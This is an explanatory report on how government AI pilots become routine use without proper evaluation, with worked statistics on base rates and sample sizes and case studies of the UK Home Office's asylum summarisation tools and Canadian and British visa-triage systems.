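# How government AI pilots become operational without evaluation

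## Pilots, operational use and the checks between them

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise interviews, sort applications, score benefit claims for the risk of fraud and answer questions from the public. An agency usually tries such a tool on a small scale first, in a pilot, and then decides whether to use it for everyone. In asylum, visas, immigration enforcement, welfare and health care, some tools have gone on to handle large numbers of real cases although nobody had shown that they worked in those settings. This section explains what a pilot can measure and which checks stand between a pilot and routine use.

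### What a pilot is for

A tool typically passes through three stages. A prototype, or proof of concept, is an early version that a team builds to find out whether the idea works. In a pilot, the agency uses the tool on a limited number of real or realistic cases, for a limited time, to find out whether to use it more widely. Operational use, which engineers call production, is routine use on real cases with no planned end date. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in *AI transition stages and dimensions*, gives the example of a tool that summarises policy documents. Staff first try it on historical case files. A small group of officers in one division then uses it on redacted real documents. Finally, the whole agency gets the tool, connected to the agency's document stores.

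Officials disagree about how much a pilot should prove. In *Trying It Out* (2003), a review for Britain's Cabinet Office, the social researcher Roger Jowell wanted to reserve the word for "rigorous early evaluations" of a policy that is still open to change. He separated impact pilots, which measure a policy's effects against a comparison group, from process pilots, which work out how best to deliver it. He argued that a pilot is redundant and should not be run if ministers have already fixed the policy. The Cabinet Office's *Testing and Piloting Services* (2021) defines a pilot much more narrowly, usually as the last step before full rollout, used to fix operational and logistical problems. It should not compare alternatives or justify a business case, and if it goes well the department normally moves straight to full implementation.

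A pilot can be an experiment to find out whether a service works or a rehearsal for launching it. A rehearsal is sensible if somebody has already shown that the service works, and the Cabinet Office has other kinds of test for that, including trials against a control. But an agency may hold only a rehearsal and later cite it as evidence that the service works. Official labels do little to distinguish the two. For the US government's list of AI tools, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), counts a tool as a pilot if an agency has deployed it "in a limited test or pilot capacity". This definition covers the scale of use but not what the agency hopes to learn. PIRU, a British health-policy research unit, lists other purposes for pilots, such as starting a policy early in some places or showing other places how to carry it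 out.

Jowell also insisted that a pilot must finish before the rollout begins, since early results can mislead. One case study in the review, from long before AI pilots, shows how hard that is. Scotland piloted a court order that put drug-using offenders into treatment and regular testing. It began a phased national rollout in September 2001 based on interim findings, under political pressure and after England and Wales had already gone ahead. Some of the judges in the pilot had used the order very little when researchers evaluated it.

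For the cases below, an evaluation means a planned comparison of results with and without the tool, on outcomes chosen in advance. This is roughly what HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's evaluation manual, calls impact evaluation. The manual's broader definition of evaluation also covers how staff deliver a policy and what it costs. A pilot is the natural time for such a comparison. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) suggests choosing at random which staff get a tool first, so that those still waiting form the comparison group. This is no longer possible once everyone has the tool. In a hypothetical example from the same guidance, a health service extends a patient-monitoring tool from 300 doctors' practices to all of England and asks for an evaluation a year later. By then the evaluators cannot run a randomised trial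 or collect data from before the launch, so they must rely on whatever routine data exist.

### Three questions a pilot can answer

A pilot can show whether the tool runs, whether it saves staff time, and whether decisions are as good as before, but each of these needs separate evidence.

The easiest question to settle is whether the tool runs, meaning that staff can log in, the tool connects to the case system, and output appears. According to *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025), small pilots are good at revealing practical obstacles and let the team make changes as it goes. This flexibility also makes their data a poor basis for firm conclusions about effectiveness.

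Time savings are harder to measure because somebody has to know how long the task took before, and often nobody does. Wil Arndt of the consultancy OXD reports in *Your AI pilot might finally tell you how your service performs* (2026) that few of the government services the firm has worked with have clear measures at the step where an AI tool would sit. OXD sells this kind of advice, but any agency can easily check for the gap itself. Canada publishes standards for more than 1,000 services, but each standard covers a service from end to end. Without a baseline, agencies tend to fall back on asking users what they think. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, in *Learning about employees' experience and support needs while using AI* (2025), studied how employees used AI tools and what help they needed, and recommended that future rollouts focus on validating benefits such as time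 savings. Studying use first and benefits later is reasonable for an office assistant but would be risky for a tool that affects who gets asylum.

Decision quality is the hardest to measure because it requires an independent view of what the right decision was. An invented example in the UK evaluation guidance measures quality alongside time. Evaluators randomly assign civil servants to work with or without an AI summarising tool. Notes take an average of 3 hours 15 minutes with the tool and 4 hours 55 minutes without it. A panel, including an expert who does not know which notes had help from the tool, then scores a random selection for accuracy and quality. The scores are 80% and 81%. The department needs these scores to call the time saving a gain, and the evaluators in the example still warn that the result may not hold at scale.

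A positive answer to one question about a tool does not settle the others. A system can display a fraud score beside every claim even if the score is unrelated to fraud. Staff may save time because they have stopped reading the originals, so a summary that omits the decisive fact leads to a quick but wrong decision. A tool might also improve decisions but take more time, because officials look into things they would have missed. The Australian agency's table of stages shows how easily quality can go unmeasured. It lists functional performance and scientific test measures under the proof of concept, which uses synthetic data, and user satisfaction and business impact under the pilot, which uses real data. The agency's own example does collect officers' feedback on accuracy, but a team that followed the table exactly could reach production without counting errors on real cases.

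### The gates

A gate is a check that a tool must pass before it moves to the next stage, overseen by someone with the power to stop it. Without that power, the check is just paperwork. Names and order vary, but the usual sequence is legal basis, privacy and equality assessment, accuracy test, security approval, purchase, the decision to expand, and monitoring. Some governments make several of these steps mandatory. According to the National Law Review's summary of the rules, US agencies must test a tool and assess its impact before using it for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

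At the legal check, lawyers ask whether the law lets the agency use these data for this purpose, and whether an official must make the decision personally. The UK government's AI principles for its departments call for early legal advice on data protection, intellectual property and equality. Lawyers can stop a tool that would use records the agency has no right to use, but they cannot say how often the tool makes mistakes. Their advice covers only the use the team described to them, so it goes out of date if a tool that began by sorting files starts to influence outcomes.

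An impact assessment is a written analysis, made before a tool is used, of whom it could harm and how the agency will prevent that harm. Privacy assessments cover personal data, and equality assessments cover effects on groups such as women, disabled people or ethnic minorities. The UK government's *AI governance* page calls for a risk assessment at the design stage that also considers misuse and human error. A careful assessor can spot a data field that the tool does not need, or one, such as postcode, that stands in for ethnicity. But the assessor is making a prediction, and a rating such as "low risk of bias" is untested until someone counts the tool's errors by group.

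In the accuracy test, or pre-deployment testing, testers run the tool on cases whose right answer they know and measure its errors before it is used on real cases at scale. British departments have a shared framework for this, the *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, with tests before, during and after development. Testing finds frequent errors but tends to miss rare ones, and it cannot find errors on kinds of case that the testers left out. In fraud work, the "right answer" is often what an earlier investigator concluded, and the test then measures agreement with past practice.

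Agencies that test only a tool's accuracy also learn little about what officials do with its output. Most agencies keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person formally makes each decision. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, warn that this review becomes a formality when an institution lacks qualified reviewers with clear authority to overrule the tool. Evaluations therefore need to test the official and the tool together.

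Security specialists check who can access the data, where the supplier stores it and how well the system withstands attack. Their work can prevent a serious leak, but it gives them no reason to read the tool's summaries, which could all be wrong even if every file is stored safely.

An agency has leverage when it buys AI, because a supplier that wants the contract has a motive to share test results and agree to performance terms. But agencies find this leverage hard to use. Officials at five agencies, including the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, told the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that early testing and continuous evaluation were among their main difficulties in buying AI. Buyers check products against the specification, so an inaccurate product can win if most of the marks go to price and features. Buyers may never review a free trial or a new function in software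 the agency already owns.

The decision to expand a pilot should bring together the evidence collected so far. The UK government's *Test and Learn* (2026) asks teams to agree their decision criteria before testing begins, so that nobody mistakes an encouraging early result for proof. Legara and colleagues describe a working review process in a large public school system. Reviewers there kept a tool that listens to children read, and looks for signs of learning difficulty, in a limited pilot. Before any wider use, they wanted the tool validated against the existing screening method, access to its risk scores limited, and a route set up for referring children to qualified help. But reviewers can weigh only the evidence that exists, so if a pilot recorded only time saved, the decision will rest on that.

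Monitoring comes after launch, and counts as a gate only if someone can switch the tool off. Its main target is drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as cases or software change. The Central Digital and Data Office's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) lists drift among the dangers of weak testing, and the UK government's *AI Playbook Posters* add bias and, for tools that write text, hallucinations (made-up statements). Because monitoring detects change, it can miss a tool that has been poor since its first day. In fraud work, investigators never learn about the fraud a tool missed unless they also check some unflagged claims at random.

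### Why good test figures can mislead

Suppose a welfare agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. This share is called the base rate. The agency's tool catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 11,400 | 88,600 | 100,000 |

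The hit rate, also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be what the tool was looking for. Here it is 1,600 out of 11,400, or 14%, so about six out of seven people the tool flags have done nothing wrong. The hit rate is low because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, not because of the tool's detection rate. Wrongly flagging 10% of the honest claims therefore produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. To reach a hit rate of even 50% with the same 80% detection rate, the agency would have to cut wrong flags from 10% of honest claims to about 1.6%.

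The same figures support quite different descriptions of the tool. It classifies 89.8% of claims correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would be right 98% of the time. A claim it flags is seven times as likely to be a hit as one picked at random, where the chance is 2%. Whether the tool is good enough depends on what happens to a claimant who is flagged. The 9,800 wrong flags may be tolerable if an official just takes a quick second look at each file, but if the agency suspends payment, 9,800 households go without money.

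Another invented example in the UK evaluation guidance also confuses a rate with a number. Grant officers with an AI fraud detector reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, while officers without it reject 5% of a similar number. Because appeals succeed at the same rate in both groups, the guidance wrongly concludes that the extra rejections did not affect more legitimate applicants. If appeals overturn, say, 4% of rejections in each group, the officers without the tool wrongly rejected at least 40 people and those with it at least 80.

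Small samples can also miss a substantial error rate. Agencies often check a tool or process with a dip sample, a small selection of finished cases pulled for review. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 50 cases is (1 − *p*)^50. At a true rate of 2%, that happens 36% of the time. The chance falls below 5%, the usual threshold for ruling something out, only when the true rate reaches about 6%. The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for this limit. After *n* cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 50 cases that is 6%, which would mean 6,000 errors in 100,000 cases.

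Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 cases with no errors, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures assume random sampling and a checker who spots every error. If the checker notices only half of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate doubles. Results for subgroups are even less certain. If five of the 50 cases concern people who speak a particular language and all five have no errors, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 45%. In the fraud example, 50 random claims contain one fraudulent claim on average and often none, so the sample provides almost no evidence about whether the tool can detect fraud.

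### Why pilot results shrink at scale

Even a pilot with enough cases shows only how the system performed under the pilot's conditions. Under the UK evaluation guidance, evaluators should ask whether findings will hold at larger scale, over time and in other settings, and there are ordinary reasons to expect they will not.

Agencies tend to choose pilot sites with a willing manager, working computers and no large backlog. Settings differ more than planners expect. The British prison and probation service tried out a new course for offenders in three prisons and two probation regions. According to the *Test and Learn* guide, more people dropped out in the community than in prison because those outside faced competing demands. A trial in prisons alone would have missed this difference.

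Relying on volunteers creates a similar problem, because people who sign up for a pilot are often curious about the tool and willing to work around its faults. In the guidance's example of the patient-monitoring tool, the 300 practices had registered to take part, but the rollout reached every practice, including those that had ignored the invitation.

Pilots also get extra checking, which helps make them safe. But because people catch the tool's mistakes before they do harm, the results reflect the checkers' work as well as the tool's. Agencies rarely keep up this level of checking when they expand a tool's use. At half an hour each, the 11,400 flags in the fraud example would take 5,700 hours, more than a year's work for three full-time investigators. If the agency has not hired them, each flag will get less than half an hour.

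The cases in a pilot can also be unrepresentative of those in operational use. A cautious team starts with simple ones, such as complete files in a common language, and leaves the awkward ones for later. Because real fraud is rare, developers of detection tools build test sets with plenty of it, which can also make a tool look better than it will in operational use. On a test set of 1,000 claims, half of them fraudulent, the fraud tool from the table above would correctly flag 400 and wrongly flag 50, so 89% of its flags would be correct. An agency that planned its investigations on that figure would expect one flag in nine to be wrong, but in operational use six in seven would be.

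## AI summaries in British asylum decisions

Checks on a tool's output during a pilot can make its results look better than they will be at full scale, and this seems to have happened in the British asylum system. In 2024 the Home Office, the interior ministry that decides asylum claims, piloted two tools built on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One summarises interviews with claimants, and the other answers caseworkers' questions about claimants' home countries. During the pilot, specialists read every interview summary and removed 9% before caseworkers could use them. By the end of April 2026 all asylum caseworkers had both tools, and nothing the Home Office has published suggests that specialists still read each summary first.

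### What the two tools do

A person who claims asylum in the UK usually has a registration interview and then a much longer one about why they fear persecution. A caseworker, known as a decision-maker, grants or refuses the claim in writing, and a refused claimant can normally appeal to a judge. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which three barristers wrote for Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, describes this process. The decision-maker does not have to be the person who held the interview, so some know the claimant's account only from the record.

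The legal test has two steps. The decision-maker first asks whether the claimant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or a political opinion, that would make them fear persecution, and whether they do fear it. The decision-maker then asks whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution if the claimant returned. The first step depends mostly on the claimant's account, and the second mostly on conditions in the country they would return to. Decision-makers must consider all the material facts on both.

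Each tool handles one of these bodies of evidence. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat window that finds and summarises passages from the Home Office's country policy notes. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o model through Microsoft's cloud service, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so its conclusions need some care, but it took its facts from ministers' answers and letters and replies to freedom of information requests.

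A summary can mislead a decision-maker even if every sentence in it is true. If a claimant mentions a second arrest only on page 38 of the transcript and the summary omits it, nothing in the summary would prompt the decision-maker to look for it. Doubtful statements would also be hard to trace, because the designers of the pilot version left out references to the transcript to keep the tool simple.

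### The 2024 pilots

The main source on the pilots is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The department tested ACS in two decision-making units and APS in two others. It chose these units because they were available, and the evaluators warn that they may not be representative of other units. In each unit, some decision-makers used the tool and others did not.

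| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Logged cases with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Logged cases without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies | 26 of 60, then 6 of 45 | 39 of 50 |
| Follow-up interviews | 11 | 10 |

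Participants using ACS logged a saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, so reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Participants using APS logged a saving of 37 minutes, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. No group used both tools, so nobody measured the one-hour saving that the two figures add up to.

The APS groups had a similar mix of nationalities and types of claim, so easier cases are unlikely to explain the saving. The evaluators did not report the same check for ACS, or explain how they decided who got either tool. If managers gave ACS to faster or keener staff, some of the 23-minute saving came from the staff rather than the tool.

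The first survey of ACS users drew 26 replies. Of these, 20 people (77%) said the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 17 (65%) wanted to keep using the tool, but only 11 (42%) felt it gave the right amount of information. The evaluators dropped the second survey because only six people answered it. More APS users replied. Of those, 79% trusted the tool's account of the country notes, but only 54% would have carried on using it, compared with 65% for ACS.

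The evidence on decision quality is weaker still. Reviewers re-examined a dip sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, the Home Office's system for recording quality checks. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups and traced none of the faults to ACS. But the evaluators did not publish the sample size or the proportions. Even if the reviewers had checked all 334 and 95 logged ACS cases, and about half of all decisions normally passed, chance alone could produce a gap of about 11 percentage points between the groups. With 50 decisions from each group, the gap could be about 20 points. The tool could therefore have made decisions noticeably worse without the evaluators detecting it. In their summary, the evaluators fairly write that the tools "did not appear" to affect quality, but in their conclusion they state flatly that ACS had no impact.

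Calibre scores are also an uncertain measure of quality. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reported on the core decision-making units. Inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's figure for the same year was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two.

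The evaluators said the pilots were too small to test whether the tools affected some groups of claimants differently from others, and asked for a larger sample before anyone judged value for money. They recommended that the Home Office fix the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitor accuracy and use continuously in the early stages, and carry out a full evaluation after deployment.

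### The filter that made the pilot safe

In the ACS pilot, technical specialists, the staff who check and advise decision-makers, reviewed every summary for accuracy before use. They removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without the tool. This review was the pilot's most important feature, but the evaluators mention it only in passing, in the section on users' experience.

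The pilot therefore tested the tool combined with specialist review. The dip sample covers only decisions made using summaries that a specialist had already approved. Even then, 23% of users reported that they were not fully confident in the information. The evaluators collected no evidence on what decision-makers do with a faulty summary, because the specialists had removed every faulty one they found. Without that review, safety depends on decision-makers catching the errors themselves.

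The time saving also excludes the time specialists spent checking summaries. A specialist has to know what is in the transcript to notice that a summary omits something, and decision-makers without the tool spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript. Unless specialists checked each summary in under 23 minutes, the tool and the filter together took more staff time than they saved. The evaluators did not publish how long the checks took. At full scale, the Home Office probably could not keep both the filter and the time saving.

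On 20 April 2026 Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, confirmed in a written parliamentary answer, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), that specialists had reviewed all the pilot summaries before use. Four days later a member of Parliament asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In his answer of 28 April, also titled *Asylum*, Norris did not mention any check before use. He said that decision-makers must read all the evidence, that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions, and that the department was setting out the same evaluation and feedback arrangements for ACS as for APS, which were testing by specialists and an inbox for reporting errors.

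Figures released later also suggest that specialists no longer read every summary before use. Specialists checked 203 ACS summaries between April and July 2026, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an account of the investigation from the Electronic Immigration Network, an immigration law information service. If specialists were still reading every summary before use, caseworkers could have used only 203 in the first three months that the tool was available to all of them. That is hard to believe when tens of thousands of claims were awaiting a decision. The department may have an undisclosed automated check, but Norris did not mention one when asked.

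### How the tools reached every caseworker

The Home Office published the evaluation on 29 April 2025 and gave APS to all asylum decision-makers that July. ACS followed on 27 April 2026. One of Norris's answers of 28 April gives that date, but according to another answer published the same day, ACS had not become operational.

The Home Office did not name anyone, in the evaluation or in these answers, as having approved either rollout. The only outside body Norris mentioned was the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce, which reviewed and agreed the method used in the pilots. Its agreement does not show that it thought the results justified giving the tools to everyone, and the evaluation recommended more work first.

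The evaluators wanted known limitations fixed before a full rollout. The limitation users raised most clearly was the lack of transcript references, and ministers did not say in their answers whether the designers had added them. For APS, the Home Office trained caseworkers before launch but set up the inbox for reporting errors only afterwards, and it had no standard operating procedure for using the tool, as Norris acknowledged in the Home Office's *Asylum* answer of 13 April. In the same answer, Norris reported that specialists were still testing APS. By August, Anna Turley, Norris's successor as minister, had confirmed that this testing had stopped.

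ACS has not yet had a full evaluation. Norris promised follow-up work "in due course", but the best time for it has passed. The Home Office had a year between publishing the pilot results and launching the tool, and could have introduced it to the core asylum operation's 15 decision-making units a few at a time, in random order. Evaluators will now have to compare decisions before and after the launch, and staff turnover, new targets and changes in the mix of claims will all affect that comparison. The official quality statistics may not help much, since the department delayed publishing its 2024/25 figures while it reviewed its method. Tuckett noted a plan to relabel some unsatisfactory decisions as "correct decisions with errors".

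### What the checks after launch found

Specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them (22%). The criteria became public through a freedom of information reply quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). Specialists mark each summary on five criteria, but it fails only if they find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. A low mark for relevance, which includes whether the summary omits the most important facts, cannot fail it by itself. A specialist could presumably still fail a summary with a serious omission as not useful, but the published rule does not require it.

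Summaries that fail or raise concerns go to a second review. Specialists reviewed 56 of these and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203. The published first-stage results show 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unexplained. If specialists had not finished marking those 19, the first-stage failure rate among finished summaries would be 24%.

A sample of 203 summaries is large enough to give a useful estimate if specialists picked them at random. In that case, the true first-stage failure rate probably lies between 17% and 28%, and the rate after both reviews between 11% and 20% (95% ranges). The Home Office has not said how it picked the summaries. Both figures are too high if it chose ones that already looked doubtful, and too low if it mostly chose simple cases.

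Open Rights Group compares these results with the 9% from the pilot and concludes that error rates have risen. That may be right, but the two numbers measure different things. Specialists in the pilot rejected summaries for being inaccurate or incomplete. The newer test also fails accurate summaries that don't help introduce the case, which would push the rate up. But it has no automatic penalty for leaving out important facts, which would push the rate down. The mix of cases has also changed, from two units to the whole country, and the software, its instructions or the transcripts may have changed too. Open Rights Group's lawyers understood that the Home Office was gradually introducing technology to transcribe interviews, with no public figures on its accuracy, and ACS will repeat any mistakes in a transcript.

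Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 9% in the pilot and 22% in the first-stage checks. The Home Office has not said how many summaries the 9% was based on. If the 334 logged cases were the ones whose summaries passed, there were about 367 in total, and the 95% range for the pilot is roughly 6% to 12%. That is well below the 17% to 28% range for the first-stage checks, although it overlaps slightly with the range after the second review. Even at 6%, about one summary in 17 is faulty by the Home Office's own standards. A specialist would have removed most of the faulty summaries in the pilot, but most now presumably go to the decision-maker.

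Open Rights Group also reports that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The Home Office has not published the number of summaries, so the group assumed one for each of the 17,515 cases handled in an average month, or about 70,000 over four months. That total is implausible, because the whole backlog of initial claims was 62,171 cases at the end of September 2025. A case handled in a month may not produce a summary, and the same case can be counted in several months. ACS was also live for only the last few days of April. If the real number was 20,000, specialists checked about 1%.

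With random selection, 203 checks estimate the failure rate about as precisely for 70,000 summaries as for 20,000. But a check helps an individual claimant only if a specialist looks at that claimant's summary, and in either case almost none were checked. By comparison, the Home Office aims to routinely check the quality of 2% of decisions and 2% of interviews. Caseworkers can also report problems to the ACS inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 11% to 20% of summaries were faulty, these reports would cover only a tiny fraction of the faults, so decision-makers are either not noticing most faults or not reporting them.

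There is even less evidence about APS in routine use, and the best of it comes from the inspectors' survey of decision-makers in summer 2025. Of the 252 who said whether they had used APS, 95 had. Of the 138 who gave a view on the accuracy of the AI tools they had used, 72 agreed that the tools provided accurate and relevant information and 21 disagreed. That question covered all AI tools, so the answers are only a rough guide to APS. Tuckett reported that the reliability of APS varied. Inspectors also found signs that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters, which the Home Office does not allow.

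### Saving time while reading everything

Ministers say that ACS saves 23 minutes a case and that decision-makers still read all the evidence. Illingworth argues that these claims conflict, because the 23 minutes come from the time spent reviewing transcripts, so ACS saves time only to the extent that decision-makers read the summary instead of the transcript.

People read a long document faster if they already know its outline, and many decision-makers have heard the evidence before. In the inspectors' survey, 73% of respondents said their unit always or often used a model called "interview-decide", in which the interviewer apparently goes on to decide the claim. For these interviewers, the summary may replace a second look at a familiar transcript, and some pilot users described it as a refresher. A decision-maker who conducted the interview a week earlier loses much less by skimming the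 transcript than one who has never met the claimant.

But the Home Office has no evidence that this is how the time was saved. Participants recorded their own times, and the evaluators did not report whether anyone measured how much of the transcript they read. System logs could show how long each transcript was open. A better test would be to take finished cases, remove an important fact from some of the summaries, ask decision-makers to work through the cases as usual, and count how many notice the omission. This would also show what happens without the specialists' filter. The pilot interviews cannot replace such a test. No interviewee felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them and cannot report missing a fact they never saw.

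Working conditions make it more likely that decision-makers skip parts of the transcript. In the inspectors' survey, 84% of respondents said that senior managers put quantity first, while 2% said quality. Under 5% agreed that their targets were set at the right level. The Home Office had raised productivity targets in July 2025, the same month all decision-makers got APS. A decision-maker who is behind on a target has a strong reason to read only the fluent two-page summary.

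Checks on finished decisions would not reliably reveal facts omitted from the AI summaries. Under the routine quality framework, checkers assess whether the decision-maker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. If a fact is missing from both the summary and the decision, a checker will notice only by going back to the transcript. Turley confirmed that the monthly quality check does not cover the summaries.

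Open Rights Group has also looked for the promised saving in the Home Office's figures. From April 2026 the average number of initial decisions a month was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. Faster reading has not so far produced more decisions, but these figures do not show that ACS slowed anyone down. Inspectors had found that 42% of decision-makers were leaving each year, and the department prioritises some claims over others. A saving of 23 minutes would also be hard to see in national totals, because the interview alone takes about two hours.

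### The Home Office's defence and its critics

The department's main defence is that a human makes every decision, using the full transcript and the full country notes, and the tools only assist. The Home Office also did more than many agencies do: it ran a comparison group, published the 9% figure along with the other results, and admitted the study's limits. Ministers point to staff training and the feedback inbox, and they reject an independent audit for now because the tools are still in "early deployment and iteration". That reason is hard to accept because the department has already given the tools to every caseworker.

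The barristers' central argument is that a person who makes the final decision is a safeguard only if that person sees what the tool left out. They argue that both tools write new text instead of pointing to the original, so they can leave out facts that the decision-maker must consider by law. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they think the practice could be unlawful in several ways. The Home Office may have failed in its duty to make reasonable inquiries about the tools' accuracy before using them, and a decision based on a faulty summary may rest on a material error of fact. The barristers are firmest about fairness, arguing that claimants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim and to see the summary, since they are best placed to correct it. The Home Office currently neither tells claimants about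 the AI nor shows them the summary.

Lawyers for a campaign group wrote the opinion, and no court has ruled on its argument. The Home Office could reply that claimants can already correct the transcript, which is the official evidence. That reply works only if decision-makers read the transcript. The evidence on whether they do is missing, and the question about time depends on it too.

The lawyers also assessed the tools against the AI Playbook for the UK Government, February 2025 guidance that asks departments to understand the limits of their AI tools, document how they review them and have a board to oversee them. According to Open Rights Group's June 2026 briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, the Home Office has confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles and cited the pilots in its explanation. The pilots finished two months before the Playbook came out, but both rollouts,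 which exposed every claimant to the tools, came after it.

Neither tool appears on the government's public algorithm register, where departments publish required details about their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Home Office's only entry is for a tool that sorts visitor visa applications. The department says that work on the asylum tools began before registration became mandatory and that it is filling in the records retrospectively. Other public bodies, including the courts service and the schools inspectorate, have registered their summarising tools.

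Outsiders have struggled to get more detail. The evaluators reported that the Home Office had completed equality assessments, but the department refused to release the one for ACS to the campaign group Foxglove, according to the technology news site Computing. In April 2026 another minister, Mike Tapp, said in the Home Office's *Asylum* answer on impact assessments that the department was updating them and intended to publish them once ACS was operational. It had still not published them in October. The data protection assessments are public only in redacted form, and the department has refused to release the instructions it gives the model.

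The Information Commissioner's Office has backed some of this secrecy. Its decision of 8 June, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), found that the Home Office could withhold requested information about the evaluation of the pilots because the material related to the making of government policy and others had supplied some of it in confidence. The ruling did not assess the quality of the pilots, but it makes it hard for outsiders to find out how large the dip sample was or how long the specialists spent on each summary.

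An inspection could reveal more, since inspectors can examine case files and question staff. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, pay for an independent evaluation and ask the Chief Inspector to investigate. The last inspection of asylum casework finished in December 2025, when few decision-makers had used ACS, and its report contained one paragraph on AI.

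## Sorting visa applications in Canada and Britain

Canada's immigration department checks the tool that sorts its visitor visa applications far more thoroughly than the Home Office checks its asylum summaries. Every day, officers decide a tenth of the files that the tool has approved, without knowing that it approved them, and for nearly two years after launch they agreed with it 99% of the time. But the tool learned its rules from officers' past decisions, so the check can show that it imitates officers well, but not that the officers were right. Canada also used the tool on more than a million applications before publishing an impact assessment. In 2020, after a legal challenge, Britain withdrew a sorting tool that counted some nationalities against applicants.

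### How the Canadian tool works

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) must decide whether each visitor visa applicant is eligible and admissible. An eligible applicant meets the conditions of the visa, including that they will leave Canada when their permitted stay ends. An admissible applicant has nothing in their security, criminal, medical or financial record that rules them out. Officers used to decide both questions on every application.

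By 2018 the number of applications was growing fast, above all from China and India, and the minister had instructions to cut processing times. *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC*, by two of the department's officials (Laferrière and McPherson, 2019), describes a pilot that began with online applications from China in April 2018 and added those from India in August. Nalbandian (2021) interviewed civil servants about the project for *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*. IRCC chose visitor visas because the decisions were fairly simple, the stakes were lower than for permanent residence, the need was great and there was plenty of data. Nalbandian adds that the stakes are not low for someone trying to visit a dying relative.

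Rules written by experienced officers first pick out files with signs of trouble or missing papers, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. Those files skip the tool and go to an officer. A second set of rules, which a machine-learning program derived from thousands of past decisions, then sorts the remaining files into three tiers. The shares below come from the Chinese pilot and add up to 101% because of rounding.

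| Route | Share of online applications | Who decides eligibility | Who decides admissibility and the final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by officers' rules | 38% | Officer | Officer |
| Tier 1 (low complexity) | 40% | Tool, automatically | Officer |
| Tier 2 (medium complexity) | 11% | Officer | Officer |
| Tier 3 (high complexity) | 12% | Officer | Officer |

A typical Tier 1 applicant has visited Canada before without problems. The tool cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and an officer still opens every file. But IRCC tells officers not to revisit eligibility on a Tier 1 file unless the admissibility check or the passport turns up something relevant. So for two in five Chinese applicants in the pilot, the tool in practice decided whether they were likely to go home. The official decision-maker for every automatic approval was a director general, who had approved the officers'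 rules.

Other agencies could copy the designers' choice of a model whose rules people can read. The designers built hundreds of models and found that the opaque ones performed only slightly better. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the rules as if-then statements that lawyers, policy staff and migration officers review before use. In 2019 Laferrière and McPherson told their audience that the machine automatically adjusted its factors, using data on visitors who broke their conditions. IRCC now says that staff control every update.

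### Agreement with officers

Developers train such a model on old applications and the decision an officer made on each. The model learns to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. Nalbandian reports that the training data came from applications approved in 2015–2017, but a model also needs refusals to learn how they differ from approvals, and IRCC refers to previously reviewed applications.

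The right decision on a visitor visa depends on what the applicant would do, above all whether they would leave on time. IRCC can partly find this out for people it admits, but nobody can find it out for people it refuses, so every mistaken refusal stays in the training data as if it were correct.

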